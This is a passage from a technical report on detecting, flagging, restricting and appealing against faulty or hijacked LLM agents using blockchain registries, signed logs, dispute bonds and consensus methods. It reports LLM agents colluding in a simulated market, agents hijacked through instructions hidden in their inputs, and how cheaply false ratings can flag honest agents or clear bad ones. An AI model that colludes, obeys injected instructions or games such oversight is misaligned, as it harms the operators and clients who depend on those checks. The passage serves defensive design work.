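An operator could publish a flag as feedback with a negative value, a tag such as "suspected", a link to the evidence package, and the package's hash. In Ethereum's text, the score and tags go into storage, while the link and hash appear only in the event. Another contract could therefore read an agent's flag from the registry, but not the hash of the evidence.

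Only the address that gave the feedback can revoke it. Revoking an entry marks it as revoked but doesn't delete it, and the function that lists an agent's feedback omits revoked entries unless the caller asks for them. The effect on the agent's score depends on who calculates it. The explorer that Quicknode (2026) describes excludes revoked feedback from an agent's feedback score but still counts it in a "reliability" sub-score, where many revocations make an agent look less reliable. An honest agent could rank lower because an operator flagged it by mistake and then withdrew the flag.

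Anyone can append a response to any piece of feedback, again as a link and a hash. Ethereum's examples are an agent that shows it gave a refund and a data service that labels the feedback as spam. This gives a flagged agent's owner a public right of reply that BlockA2A lacks. But the summary function returns only the number of ratings and their average, so the owner's reply has no effect on a contract that relies on that summary. The summary also counts ratings from fake clients unless the caller specifies which clients to include.

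The *Validation Registry* is for independent checks. The agent's owner or operator names a validator and supplies a link to the inputs and outputs of a job, normally with a hash. The validator, which might rerun the job or check a cryptographic proof, answers with a number from 0 to 100 and can add a link to its evidence. It can answer more than once, such as with a provisional result and then a final one. Only the owner or operator can request a check, so an accuser can't use this registry to force one. The registry is better suited to an owner who wants to clear a flagged agent, but the owner also chooses the validator, so readers have to decide whether they trust that choice.

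Few owners can use the Validation Registry yet. According to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), it ran only on test networks in late April, while the Identity and Reputation registries were live on all the main networks listed. The Validation Registry's developers were still working on how to handle attestations from secure hardware. The deployment 0G Labs announced in July also had only the Identity and Reputation registries.

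None of the three ERC-8004 registries keeps the off-chain files available, so an operator still has to arrange storage for the evidence. De Rossi and colleagues listed incentives for keeping the files available only as a possible future direction.

### The ERC-8259 threat registry

*ERC-8259*, a draft that its author posted on an Ethereum forum for comment, is closer to what flagging needs. It proposes an identity registry, a reputation score from 0 to 1,000 and a registry of threat reports. Each report contains the agent's identifier, a threat level, a change to the agent's score, a link to further information, the time and the reporter's address. The levels are:

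- 0: benign
- 1: anomalous behaviour
- 2: suspicious pattern
- 3: exploit attempt
- 4: confirmed malicious

The report has a link but no field for an evidence hash, so a reporter could replace the file after publishing the accusation. The interface also has no function for withdrawing a report. Both would be easy to add, but the scale is harder to fix because it treats proof and malice as the same thing. For instance, no level fits the careless validator operators whom Ethereum slashed.

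The draft also suggests that a smart contract allow agents with a reputation above 700 and a threat level of 0 or 1, restrict those with a reputation of 300 to 700, and reject those with a reputation below 300 or a threat level of 3 or more. No rule covers an agent with a reputation of 800 and a threat level of 2, and an agent with a reputation of 500 and a threat level of 3 would be both restricted and rejected. The draft doesn't explain how to combine several reports about one agent. If the highest threat level counts, a single level-3 report would be enough to reject an agent with a perfect reputation score.

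Much therefore depends on who may file reports, which the draft leaves open. For reputation updates, it favors a mix of approved security nodes and open participation with a deposit. The safeguards under discussion are a quorum of signers for critical updates, the loss of deposits for misconduct, and a limit on how much a score can change in a given period. The limit would slow an attack on an agent's score, but it wouldn't stop a false level-3 report from triggering an immediate rejection.

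The most useful criticism in the forum thread is that the draft's score, like a bare Beta score, doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. The operator of Agent Health Monitor, a service that has scored about 20,000 agents' blockchain accounts, raised this and proposed publishing a confidence level with each score, including one for "insufficient" evidence. The draft's author agreed that the missing confidence level was a gap. Publishing the numbers of successes and failures, as in the example alert, gives the same information more exactly.

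### Speed and cost

In Zou and colleagues' test, BlockA2A took 135 milliseconds to flag an agent: 53.7 ms to collect the evidence, 55.8 ms to update the agent's governance contract, and 25.0 ms to write the alert. These add up to 134.5 ms, though their table gives 135.0. They ran everything on one server, with a local test blockchain called Hardhat, and excluded network delay. By default, Hardhat creates a new block as soon as a transaction arrives, so the two on-chain steps never had to wait for one.

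On a public blockchain, most of the time needed to publish an alert is spent waiting for a block. OB-David's study covers about 938,000 Ethereum blocks over 131 days, or one every 12 seconds. Even an alert that gets into the next block waits about six seconds on average, more than 70 times as long as BlockA2A's two on-chain steps combined. Ethereum normally treats a block as final only after about 13 minutes, and until then there is a small chance the network will replace it.

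This delay hardly matters for a flag based on weeks of task results, but it matters a great deal if a hijacked agent is making payments. In an emergency, the operator should therefore cut off access directly and publish the alert afterwards. Zou and colleagues suggest collecting evidence in parallel with the on-chain steps. That would save at most 54 ms, and the alert couldn't include a hash of the evidence package, which wouldn't exist yet.

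Ethereum and compatible blockchains measure a transaction's work in units called *gas*, and the fee is the gas used multiplied by its current price. In *DART*, each reputation update used 47,974 gas. Registering an agent used 166,078 and registering a task 168,802, because these create new entries in storage, while an update changes an existing one. These figures also come from a local Hardhat network, where an update took 5.5 ms. Saving a log of up to 20 kilobytes to IPFS took 31.7 ms, and reading it back took 2.6 ms. *DART* leaves performance on a public network for future work.

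The gas figures apply to a public blockchain better than the timings do, because gas use depends mainly on what the contract does. In the example system, writing every agent's score to the chain after each of its first 20 tasks would take 20,000 updates and about 960 million gas. At an assumed price of one billionth of an ether per unit of gas, and $3,000 per ether, this would cost about $2,900. Publishing only the 21 or so flags would cost about $3 if each flag used as much gas as a score update. BlockA2A stores every score on the blockchain, which is hard to justify when readers need the score mostly for flagged agents. Fees are also much lower on networks that run on top of Ethereum, such as Base.

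### Who may write an alert

A smart contract can check that an alert comes from an authorised key, but not that a client's complaint is true. If a single key can publish alerts, whoever steals it can flag every agent. Requiring three signatures out of five makes this harder. But if all five signers look only at the same score, their signatures add no evidence that the flag is right, so each signer should re-run at least one of the checks in the evidence package.

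A contract can accept proof of misbehaviour, such as two contradictory signed results, from anyone because it can check the proof itself. Ethereum does this for slashing. Reports based on a score or an opinion should come only from named issuers with a published method. Agent Health Monitor's operator suggested something similar for *ERC-8259*, with versioned methods that outsiders can re-run on the same data.

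Operators who use someone else's registry also need to know who can change its rules. The software library documentation *erc8004 0.4.0*, on Docs.rs, calls the ERC-8004 contract "ReputationRegistryUpgradeable". The name suggests that whoever controls upgrades could replace the contract's code, including the rules on who can give or revoke feedback. Old events would stay on the chain, but new ones could be handled under different rules.

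### A corrupted scorer

A blockchain protects an alert only after someone has written it to the chain. If the scoring program records six failures that never happened, every copy of the ledger will contain the same false score, and the hash will match the false evidence.

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines a similar weakness in SAGA, a system in which a central Provider keeps the register of agents and decides which of them may contact each other. A corrupted Provider can undermine both functions. One proposed remedy, SAGA-BFT, replicates the Provider on several machines that must agree on every decision. It needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f corrupted ones, so four machines can tolerate one.

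This protection slows the system down. SAGA-BFT handled the most common requests at about 1% of the original system's rate, even though the tests replicated only the database and not the part that makes decisions. Individual agents were affected less. In a test with components on three continents, SAGA-BFT added about 2.5 seconds to a task, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original, while the agents' language models took 8 to 34 seconds to run.

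This kind of replication works for flagging when a formula computes the score, because honest machines with the same task results always compute the same Beta score. It works less well when a language model grades the results, because honest copies may give different grades. It also can't detect a false task result that an evaluator sends to every machine. It doesn't keep the evidence confidential either, and each additional replica that holds client data is another place where that data can leak.

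Laws and colleagues also tested two remedies with lower overhead, monitoring and auditing, which detect corruption instead of preventing it. In monitoring, a separate program compares the requests that reach the Provider with the changes in its database. In auditing, ordinary-looking users make requests with known correct answers, such as registering an agent, revoking it and then trying to contact it. Monitoring kept about 95% of the original throughput, and auditing kept about 85% when audit requests made up a quarter of the load.

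Auditing would be easy to adapt to a reputation system. An auditor could run a few agents of its own, make them fail a known number of tasks and check the scores they receive. If a corrupted scorer falsified 5% of scores at random, 59 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false score. A scorer that falsified only one competitor's score would pass every check. That competitor could still defend itself by demanding to see each failure, if the alert included the number of failures and the hash of the task records.

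### Correcting a permanent record

The flag on the invoice agent turned out to be wrong, because another agent had caused two of the six failures. The operator can't delete alert 118, so it has to publish a second record that withdraws the alert and gives the corrected score. The second record also has a new evidence hash, because adding the owner's reply changed the package.

Anyone who finds only the original alert will still see the agent as suspect, so the contract should also store each agent's current status for programs to look up instead of searching old events. But nobody can correct the copies that other companies have already made, or make those companies recalculate the scores they based on the alert.

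It is better to publish fewer wrong flags in the first place. In the example system, an operator who waited for the results of planted tasks before publishing would keep nearly all the wrong flags off the permanent record. While waiting, the operator could privately warn the suspected agent's current clients.

Permanence can also be a legal problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives identifiable people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in some circumstances, to have their data erased. An alert about a large company's agent may contain no personal data, but one about a freelancer's agent probably does if others can link the agent's DID or blockchain address to the freelancer. In draft guidelines of April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts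 with data-protection principles. The board also doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the rules.

Hashing alone doesn't solve the problem, because anyone can check guesses about a short file against its hash. Including a long random number in the file, as the planted tests do, prevents this. If the operator later deletes the file and the number, the hash that remains on the chain is practically useless for identifying anyone. But the example alert would still show the agent's DID beside the word "suspected", so an operator whose agents may belong to individuals should keep the whole alert off the chain and publish only its hash. Other smart contracts then can't read the alert, but the operator can erase it.

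### Signed logs without a blockchain

An operator who keeps the alerts off the chain may not need a blockchain at all. *InterSAGE* (Zou et al., August 2026), which shares its lead authors with BlockA2A, does without one. It reports that the blockchain had limited where BlockA2A could be used, because of transaction delays, gas costs and the need for all participants to share a ledger.

The new design records each agent's actions in a chained log like PeerReview's. A protected component called the kernel holds the agent's private key and signs each entry. The language model can't access the key. An attacker who takes over the model can make the agent act harmfully, but therefore can't forge or rewrite earlier entries. The same method would work for alerts, with the operator's kernel signing each flag and withdrawal.

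Zou and colleagues rate the two designs as equally safe against an attacker who rewrites old logs. This holds only if, as they assume, nobody has compromised the kernel and the central registry of agents is honest. Those are large assumptions when the operator is the suspect. An operator who controls the kernel could sign two versions of the log, with and without an embarrassing alert, and show them to different readers. The operator could also cut off the most recent entries, leaving a shorter log that still passes every check. PeerReview relies on witnesses to catch this. The *InterSAGE* paper has no performance measurements, so it is unclear how much faster the new design is.

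As a compromise for cases that need stronger guarantees, Zou and colleagues suggest periodically publishing the log's latest hash on a blockchain or through a public timestamping service. If an operator did this daily, anyone with a copy of the log could check it against the published hash, and a different version would not match. At the prices assumed above, a year of daily hashes would cost about $50 if each used as much gas as a DART reputation update. No agent's name would appear on the chain. The main drawback is that the operator could still alter entries made since the last published hash.

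For most operators, a signed list of alerts with a daily hash seems better than writing every alert to a blockchain. It is faster and cheaper, and errors are easier to correct. Full on-chain alerts are worth the extra trouble mainly when smart contracts must react to a flag automatically, or when the agents' owners can't agree on who should maintain the list.

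## Acting on a flag: restriction, review and appeal

After BlockA2A publishes an alert, someone still has to decide what the suspected agent may do. Suspending the agent prevents further damage if it is Byzantine, but its owner loses work if it is honest. The decision depends on how likely the suspicion is to be right and how much harm each mistake would do.

### When to restrict an agent

Let p be the probability that a flagged agent is Byzantine. If the operator does nothing, the expected loss is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the harm a Byzantine agent would do. If the operator restricts the agent, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the harm the restriction does to an honest agent's owner and clients. Restricting is cheaper when

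p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a missed Byzantine agent costs 5,000 and a wrongful restriction lasting a few days costs 200. The operator should then restrict any agent whose probability of being Byzantine is above 200/5,200, or about 4%. If wrongful permanent removal costs 20,000, because the owner loses the agent's record and its clients, the operator should remove an agent only when that probability is above 20,000/25,000, or 80%.

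Flags in the example system have a precision of 47%, which justifies a restriction but not removal. Restricting a flagged agent has an expected loss of 106, compared with 2,350 for doing nothing and 10,600 for removing it.

The 47% is an average over all flagged agents, and it hides large differences between them:

| Failures in 20 tasks | Chance that the agent is Byzantine | Restrict (above 4%)? | Remove (above 80%)? |
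|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | No | No |
| 6 | 4.0% | Yes, barely | No |
| 7 | 27% | Yes | No |
| 8 | 77% | Yes | No |
| 9 | 97% | Yes | Yes |

These chances assume independent failures and correct blame, so they may be much too high when many flagged agents share a model.

Every restriction needs an expiry date, because a slow review can make even a temporary one unjustified. If the review takes so long that an honest owner loses clients worth 5,000, the threshold for restricting rises from 4% to 50%, and a flag with 47% precision no longer meets it.

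### Graded responses

Operators have options between leaving a flagged agent alone and suspending it. The table shows a range of responses for a hypothetical agent that pays suppliers.

| Response | What changes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Closer checking | A second program checks every payment | After 20 clean tasks |
| Less work | The agent gets half as many invoices and no new clients | After 20 clean tasks |
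| Lower spending limit | It can pay at most €500 at a time, instead of €10,000 | When a reviewer clears it |
| Suspension | It gets only planted test tasks | On a fixed date, unless a reviewer extends it |
| Revocation | Its identity stops working | Never |

The operator should choose the response with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a lower spending limit costs an honest owner 50 and still lets a Byzantine agent do 500 of damage, while suspension costs an honest owner 200 and prevents all damage. The lower limit is then the best choice when p is between about 1% and 23%, and suspension is the best choice above that. The operator would lower the limit for an agent with six failures and suspend one with seven.

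A restriction can contain an agent or deter it. *Deliberative Curation* proposes warnings, then limits on how often an agent can act, then suspended privileges, and finally bans. It points out that some agents keep no memory between sessions, so a warning may not affect their behaviour. Rate limits still slow the damage, and a public status page lets the owner see that something is wrong.

Deterrence can work on agents that pursue profit and know about the penalties. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI* with a simulated market where two LLM agents each decided how much of two goods to produce. Such agents often collude by taking one good each. In one version, a monitor read the public market data and moved colluding agents from Active to Warning, Fined and Suspended, with ways back to Active. Each round, the agents received a notice of their status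 and the possible penalties.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of the 90 with the monitor. A written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts made no reliable difference. The experiment tested the penalties, notices and routes back together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect deterrence to work when the chance of a sanction times its size at least equals the gain from misbehaving. Someone who hijacks another company's agent loses nothing when that company is fined, so for hijacked agents the operator has to rely on containment.

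### BlockA2A's missing state

BlockA2A has a procedure for cutting off access, Algorithm 3, which is separate from its flagging procedure. Its inputs are the agent's permissions, its activity logs and a threat signal that is either true or false. If the signal is true and the logs contain suspicious activity, the algorithm:

1. looks up the agent's resources and permitted actions through its governance contract
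2. changes the access control contract for each of them so that it refuses the agent
3. records the agent, the resource and the time on the blockchain.

An access control contract applies a rule such as "engineers may read this file between 9 am and 5 pm, unless the threat level is high". Changing such a rule is reversible in principle, so Algorithm 3 could serve as a suspension. But Zou and colleagues don't define what makes the threat signal true, and the algorithm has no step for restoring access. It also doesn't cancel the tokens that approved agents have already received, so a suspended agent may keep its access until its token expires, unless the resource checks again. Tokens that last minutes instead of days would shorten this period.

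The governance contract has only the states Created, Active and Revoked. Revocation is final so that nobody can revive a disabled identity. This makes sense when someone has stolen the agent's key, but it is a poor response to six failed tasks.

The rules for using the contract make this worse. Changing an agent's capabilities requires several signatures and a time lock, while a security operator with administrator credentials can revoke the whole identity. The quickest action in an emergency is therefore irreversible. Revocation also does little to stop a malicious owner, who can register a new identifier, but an honest owner loses a record that took years to build.

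A fourth state, Suspended, would fix most of these problems. BlockA2A's access contracts already check an agent's identity status, so changing that status could block the agent everywhere, and changing it back could restore access. One authorised operator could suspend an agent for up to three days, but extending the suspension or revoking the identity would need several signatures.

Other designs have such intermediate states. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, includes "sandboxed", "quarantined" and "under-review". But it lets agents set their own status, and a hijacked agent could report "normal", so a flagging system should accept these states only from the operator. A companion paper to Bracale Syrnikov's experiment, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), limits what the agent can do in each state. It also adds a waiting period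 between changes, which stops an agent from moving back and forth between states with every task.

Suspension should also preserve evidence, because an agent's working memory may be lost when it stops. When *AgentCity* freezes an agent, it saves the language model's full context, the list of tool calls, hashes of the agent's messages and any unfinished output. A human adjudicator then chooses one of four ways to continue, including restarting the task and giving it to another agent.

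### How a dispute works

A restriction that costs little can start before the owner has replied, but permanent removal should wait for a hearing. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. **Notice.** The operator sends the owner the evidence package, the restriction and its end date.
2. **Reply.** The owner answers each alleged failure, without paying anything.
3. **Challenge window.** If they still disagree, either side can ask for a ruling within a fixed time.
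4. **Bonds.** Both sides deposit money that they lose if the ruling goes against them.
5. **Ruling.** A program re-runs the disputed check, or a panel of people decides.
6. **Correction.** The operator updates the agent's status, score and access, and publishes the result.

Most published designs have some of these steps. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent deposits money before it starts a task. The client accepts the work by default but can challenge it within a set period by depositing a matching amount. If no program can settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. Errors discovered after this period still change the agent's reputation score, but the agent can no longer lose its deposit.

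Bonds discourage careless accusations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a user who believes an agent broke a promise deposits a bond, and the agent's provider sends the session record to a trusted verifier. If the verifier finds a violation, the user gets a payout and the bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond. The paper acknowledges that users could provoke a violation on purpose, for instance by hiding instructions in the agent's input, but they would still be paid because agents should resist such tricks. A reputation system should be more careful, because a competitor could use the same trick to get an agent flagged. The signed inputs in the evidence package would reveal the trick.

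A reasonable bond for the accuser is 200, the cost of a wrongful restriction, which is enough to fully compensate a wrongly flagged owner. At 47% precision, an operator whose wrong flags were all overturned would pay an average of 106 per flag. That equals the expected cost of restricting a flagged agent, so the operator would bear the cost of its own mistakes.

Someone also needs a reason to challenge bad claims. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, calculate when an outsider would bother. If the claimant's bond is b, the challenger's is γ × b and checking the claim costs c, a challenge pays when the probability that the claim is false exceeds

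(γ + c/b) / (1 + γ).

With equal bonds of 200 and a checking cost of 10, a challenge breaks even when the flag has a 52.5% chance of being wrong. Flags in the example are wrong 53% of the time, so challenging one at random would barely pay. Halving the challenger's bond lowers the break-even chance to 37%, but also makes frivolous challenges cheaper. The owner has more reason to challenge than an outsider, since winning also restores the agent's work. But an owner who can't afford the bond may lose by default, so the first reply should be free.

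In simulations of Recourse, the settlement system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, losses were about five times as high when claimants inflated their claims and nobody challenged them. When colluding challengers controlled half of the dispute votes, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule performed identically, so the blockchain didn't reduce losses by itself. The blockchain's advantage was that the operator couldn't refuse to pay or suppress a dispute.

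### Which disputes a contract can settle

A smart contract can settle a dispute when reliable records determine the answer. Recourse covers damage such as an agent deleting too many rows from a database. Before the agent acts, the parties agree on what it may touch, how to undo mistakes and how much each lost row is worth. If something goes wrong, the system first tries to restore the data, then pays for what it couldn't recover.

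The contract can settle a claim automatically if anyone can replay the action from public data, or if the database provider signed the record. If only the operator's own software signed it, the claim goes to arbitrators. If the claimant provides only an unsupported account, the default that the parties agreed in advance applies. In their tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues produced only records that the operator had signed, so outsiders couldn't have checked them.

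For language-model agents, a contract can settle disputes over proofs of misbehaviour and over outputs that can be tested mechanically. In the forum thread on the ERC-8004 standard by De Rossi and colleagues, the developer of a system called AgentChain describes a way to settle disputes about long computations. The two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement until one step remains, and the contract checks only that step. This takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. The default challenge window is 24 hours.

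Like PeerReview's replay, that method works only if the computation gives the same result every time. It also checks only whether the computer ran the model correctly. A correctly run model can still write a misleading summary, so people have to decide whether the summary was misleading, whether the agent had agreed to check its sources, and whether a competent agent could have made the same mistake. People may also have to judge the harm from a wrongful flag, and Recourse excludes damage to reputation because the parties can't measure it in advance.

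*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) gives an invented example of human review. A compliance agent holds up a €340,000 payment because of old press reports about the recipient. A company compliance officer, a neutral examiner and an outside compliance specialist have 72 hours to read the agent's recorded reasoning and decide whether the agent applied the rule correctly. Later panels can use their ruling as a precedent. The recorded reasoning is useful, but it may not be the real cause of the agent's decision, even if secure hardware certifies that the text is genuine.

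Small panels are also fairly easy to corrupt. AgentBond, another system described in the ERC-8004 thread, lets two of three reviewers decide. If a fifth of available reviewers are corrupt and the system picks three at random, corrupt reviewers have a majority about 10% of the time. With seven reviewers, the figure is about 3%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, notes that an appeal system also depends on who holds the final authority. It adds that reconstructing a decision requires the original inputs, the version of the procedure and the evidence the decision-makers used. The evidence package already contains most of this, so the main thing to add is a record of how the panel reached its ruling.

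### Reinstatement and probation

The outcome of a review should depend on why the agent failed. If another agent caused the failures, the operator should remove those failures from the score, lift every restriction at once and compensate the flagged agent's owner. The invoice agent from the earlier example would return with its corrected score and no probation period.

If the agent really was faulty and its owner has repaired it, its old failures may not predict how the new version will behave. The operator can keep them on record under the old release and put the new one on probation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the repair worked, and the operator reinstates the agent if it fails no more than five of 20 planted tasks. At the error rates already calculated for the six-failure rule, an agent that passes still has about a 2% chance of being Byzantine. That is below the 4% threshold for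 suspension but above the 1% threshold for a lower spending limit, so the agent could return to work with the lower limit for a while.

A hijacked agent needs new keys as well as clean software, since the attacker may have copied the old ones. The owner should also explain how the attacker got in. A planted test can't detect an attacker who still has access and is waiting to act.

Suspended agents also need planted tasks because without work they produce no new evidence, and a score that recovers only through calendar-time decay is no reason to reinstate them. Bracale Syrnikov's system lets some penalties expire, which is reasonable for a minor first offence, and allows fined agents to restore their standing by earning credits. Among existing agent systems, DART makes quarantine permanent, while MiniRep has a recovery rule.

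### Limiting harm without naming a culprit

An operator can also limit the damage that any agent could do, flagged or not. If these limits cut the loss caused by a missed Byzantine agent from 5,000 to 500, the threshold for suspension rises from 4% to 29%, and the operator can wait for eight failures instead of six. This would reduce the expected number of honest agents suspended from about 11 to 0.4, while still catching 8.7 of the ten Byzantine agents.

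One way to limit harm is to combine several agents' answers so that a few bad ones have little influence. The method that Lee and colleagues tested, Self-Anchored Consensus, does this without accusing anyone:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores them itself.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only if they score below its own.
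4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats.

An honest agent that gives a poor answer loses influence for one round, and nobody records anything against it. The network needs enough connections to keep working after each agent has ignored F neighbours, where F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that the designer expects any agent to have. Specifically, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group.

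On 500 maths problems, the method raised the accuracy of weaker honest agents from 43% to 60% in one network with an adversary present. A harder test used four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries on competition maths. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, whereas it fell to 10% under an earlier method that relies on agents' stated confidence. The honest agents would have done slightly better by ignoring all the others, so the method is most useful when some honest agents need help. It also needs 91 model calls per question for seven agents over six rounds, compared with seven if each agent answered alone. Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven or nine agents and one kind of attack. They warn that an overconfident agent could discard correct answers and keep its own mistake.

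Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced the earlier method in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* and reported that it could cope with six Byzantine agents out of seven. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. The researchers measured confidence either by asking the agent or by reading the model's internal activations with a small classifier. They tested six network shapes, including a chain, a tree, a star and a complete network, in which every agent talks to every other.

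With the classifier, the group answered correctly every time in all six network shapes, but individual agents were more accurate in well-connected networks. The average agent's accuracy rose from 14% to 100% in the complete network. It reached only 29% in a star with a Byzantine agent at the centre, because the one honest agent could reach the others only through that Byzantine agent.

These results are much weaker evidence about attackers than they appear. The "Byzantine" agents were just less capable models, and nobody told them to lie about their confidence. Zheng, Chen and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. Lamport's limit of one-third traitors still stands, because it applies to agents that may send any message. Lee tested what happens when an adversary claims full confidence. The classifier would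 be harder to manipulate than a self-report, but it needs access to the model's internals, which another company is unlikely to provide.

Payments need a different kind of limit, because averaging can't undo a transfer to a thief. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system that represents trust as a network of links with limited capacity. An agent can pay another only if links with enough spare capacity connect them, either directly or through intermediaries. Suppose two links, each with a capacity of 10, connect honest agents to a group of malicious agents. The honest agents can then have at most 20 at risk at any moment, even if the malicious group creates thousands of fake identities that vouch for one another.

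When an agent makes a payment, a smart contract reserves capacity along the route so that no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

- Positive feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth the amount paid.
- Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, only releases the capacity.
- Negative feedback destroys the reserved capacity.

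Zhang, Luo and Kate tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simpler rules, based on the number or value of positive ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities, but under AgentValve it didn't grow. Authorising a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21 and used about three times as much gas as a plain token transfer.

AgentValve's main drawback is that it also blocks honest payments. In a network of 1,055 agents based on real Ethereum transactions, it approved only half of the test payments, even with its most generous limits on routes. No route had enough capacity for 44% of them. In a denser simulated network of 8,192 agents, the same limits let every payment through, so the system may become more practical as agents build up trading relationships.

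The limit applies to the amount at risk at any one time, not to total losses. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the thief can use the same capacity again. With 20 at risk and a weekly deadline, undetected fraud could cost more than 1,000 in a year. Malicious buyers can also tie up capacity by making payments and withholding feedback, or destroy it with false complaints. The whole network grows from a few starting agents that Zhang, Luo and Kate assume are honest.

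## False ratings and fake identities

False complaints can tie up payments. If clients' ratings count towards the reputation score, a competitor can also use false complaints to get an honest agent flagged without touching its software. Similarly, the owner of a Byzantine agent can use false praise to keep the agent's score above τ.

### How many false ratings it takes

Suppose a system averages ratings from 0 to 100, and an honest agent has 20 ratings with an average of 95. Two ratings of zero lower its average to 1,900/22, or 86. A bad agent with 20 ratings and an average of 40 reaches 50 with four perfect ratings, because (800 + 400)/24 is exactly 50. In general, for an agent with n ratings and an average of m, an attacker needs

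- more than n(m − τ)/τ zeros to push the agent below τ
- at least n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings to lift it to τ.

| τ | Zeros that push the honest agent below τ | Perfect ratings that lift the bad agent to τ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 4 |
| 70 | 8 | 20 |
| 90 | 2 | 100 |

A few false low ratings can get an honest agent flagged if the threshold τ is high, and a few false high ratings can let a Byzantine agent escape a flag if it is low. The best compromise in this example is a τ of about 61, where either attack takes 11 or 12 ratings. The number of false ratings needed to flag an honest agent grows only roughly in proportion to the length of its record. With 200 honest ratings instead of 20, the honest agent would fall below 90 after 12 zeros.

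The Beta score has the same weakness. In the example system, with τ at 0.7, six false failures would flag an honest agent with 18 successes in 20 tasks, and 15 false successes would clear a Byzantine agent with ten successes in 20. Giving old results less weight makes both attacks easier, because the false reports are the newest. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, two false failures are enough to flag the honest agent and seven false successes are enough to clear the Byzantine one, no matter how long each has performed at its usual rate.

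If nothing limits the size of a rating, an attacker can move an agent's average to any value with one false rating. To move an average of n ratings from m to τ, the attacker submits a rating of (n + 1)τ − nm. When each agent has 20 ratings, a rating of −850 lowers the honest agent's average from 95 to 50, and a rating of 1,090 raises the bad agent's average from 40 to 90.

### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registry

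The ERC-8004 Reputation Registry accepts ratings of almost any size. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, point out that its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and that one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered the average to zero. They collected every rating in the registry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

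| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers suspected of being Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from suspected reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
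| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues argue that an average of ratings is a trustworthy score only if it meets four conditions:

- The ratings all measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A small share of hostile ratings can't move the average wherever the attacker likes.
- Each rating reflects a real, verifiable interaction between the client and the agent.
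- Manipulating the score costs more than the attacker could gain from it.

Clients of the registry choose their own labels and scales, so the ratings often aren't comparable. The 19 Ethereum ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, which suggests that some clients used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. On Base, 732 entries labelled "revenues" averaged about 1,640 because they recorded income.

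Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would not have stopped false ratings from inflating scores. Among ratings that seemed to use that scale, one perfect rating would have raised the median agent's score to 90, and five would have raised 68% to 88% of agents to that score, depending on the chain. Most agents had few ratings, averaging two per rated agent on Ethereum and about four on Base.

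Almost no ratings included a proof of payment or a reference to a task. Since the registry doesn't require either, Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for each request. Only 6.2% had. The others weren't necessarily dishonest, because some services are free and a client may pay from one address and rate from another, but readers of the registry can't tell which ratings are invented.

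The fourth condition failed because a rating costs only its transaction fee. At the median fee on Base, even the hardest attack in the first table, which takes 100 perfect ratings, would cost 27 cents. Among Base agents with payments the researchers could attribute, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one rating. This comparison is weak evidence of how tempting the attack is, because the sums are tiny and past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain.

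The protocol's designers did not intend the raw average to be used as a trust signal. Their specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. The summary function requires callers to list the clients whose ratings should count, and also lets them select a single label. When De Rossi and colleagues published their first draft in August 2025, they already expected specialised services to do the scoring.

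Xiong and colleagues accept that this was the intention, but argue that the defences don't work yet because the expected services for rating reviewers don't exist, labels have no standard meaning, and any outside service has to start from the same unverified ratings. One service, Helixa, already ignores the raw average and computes its own score for agents on Base, but this protects only its users. An operator who compares the registry's average with τ is using it in a way its designers advise against.

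### Tracing fake reviewers by their funding

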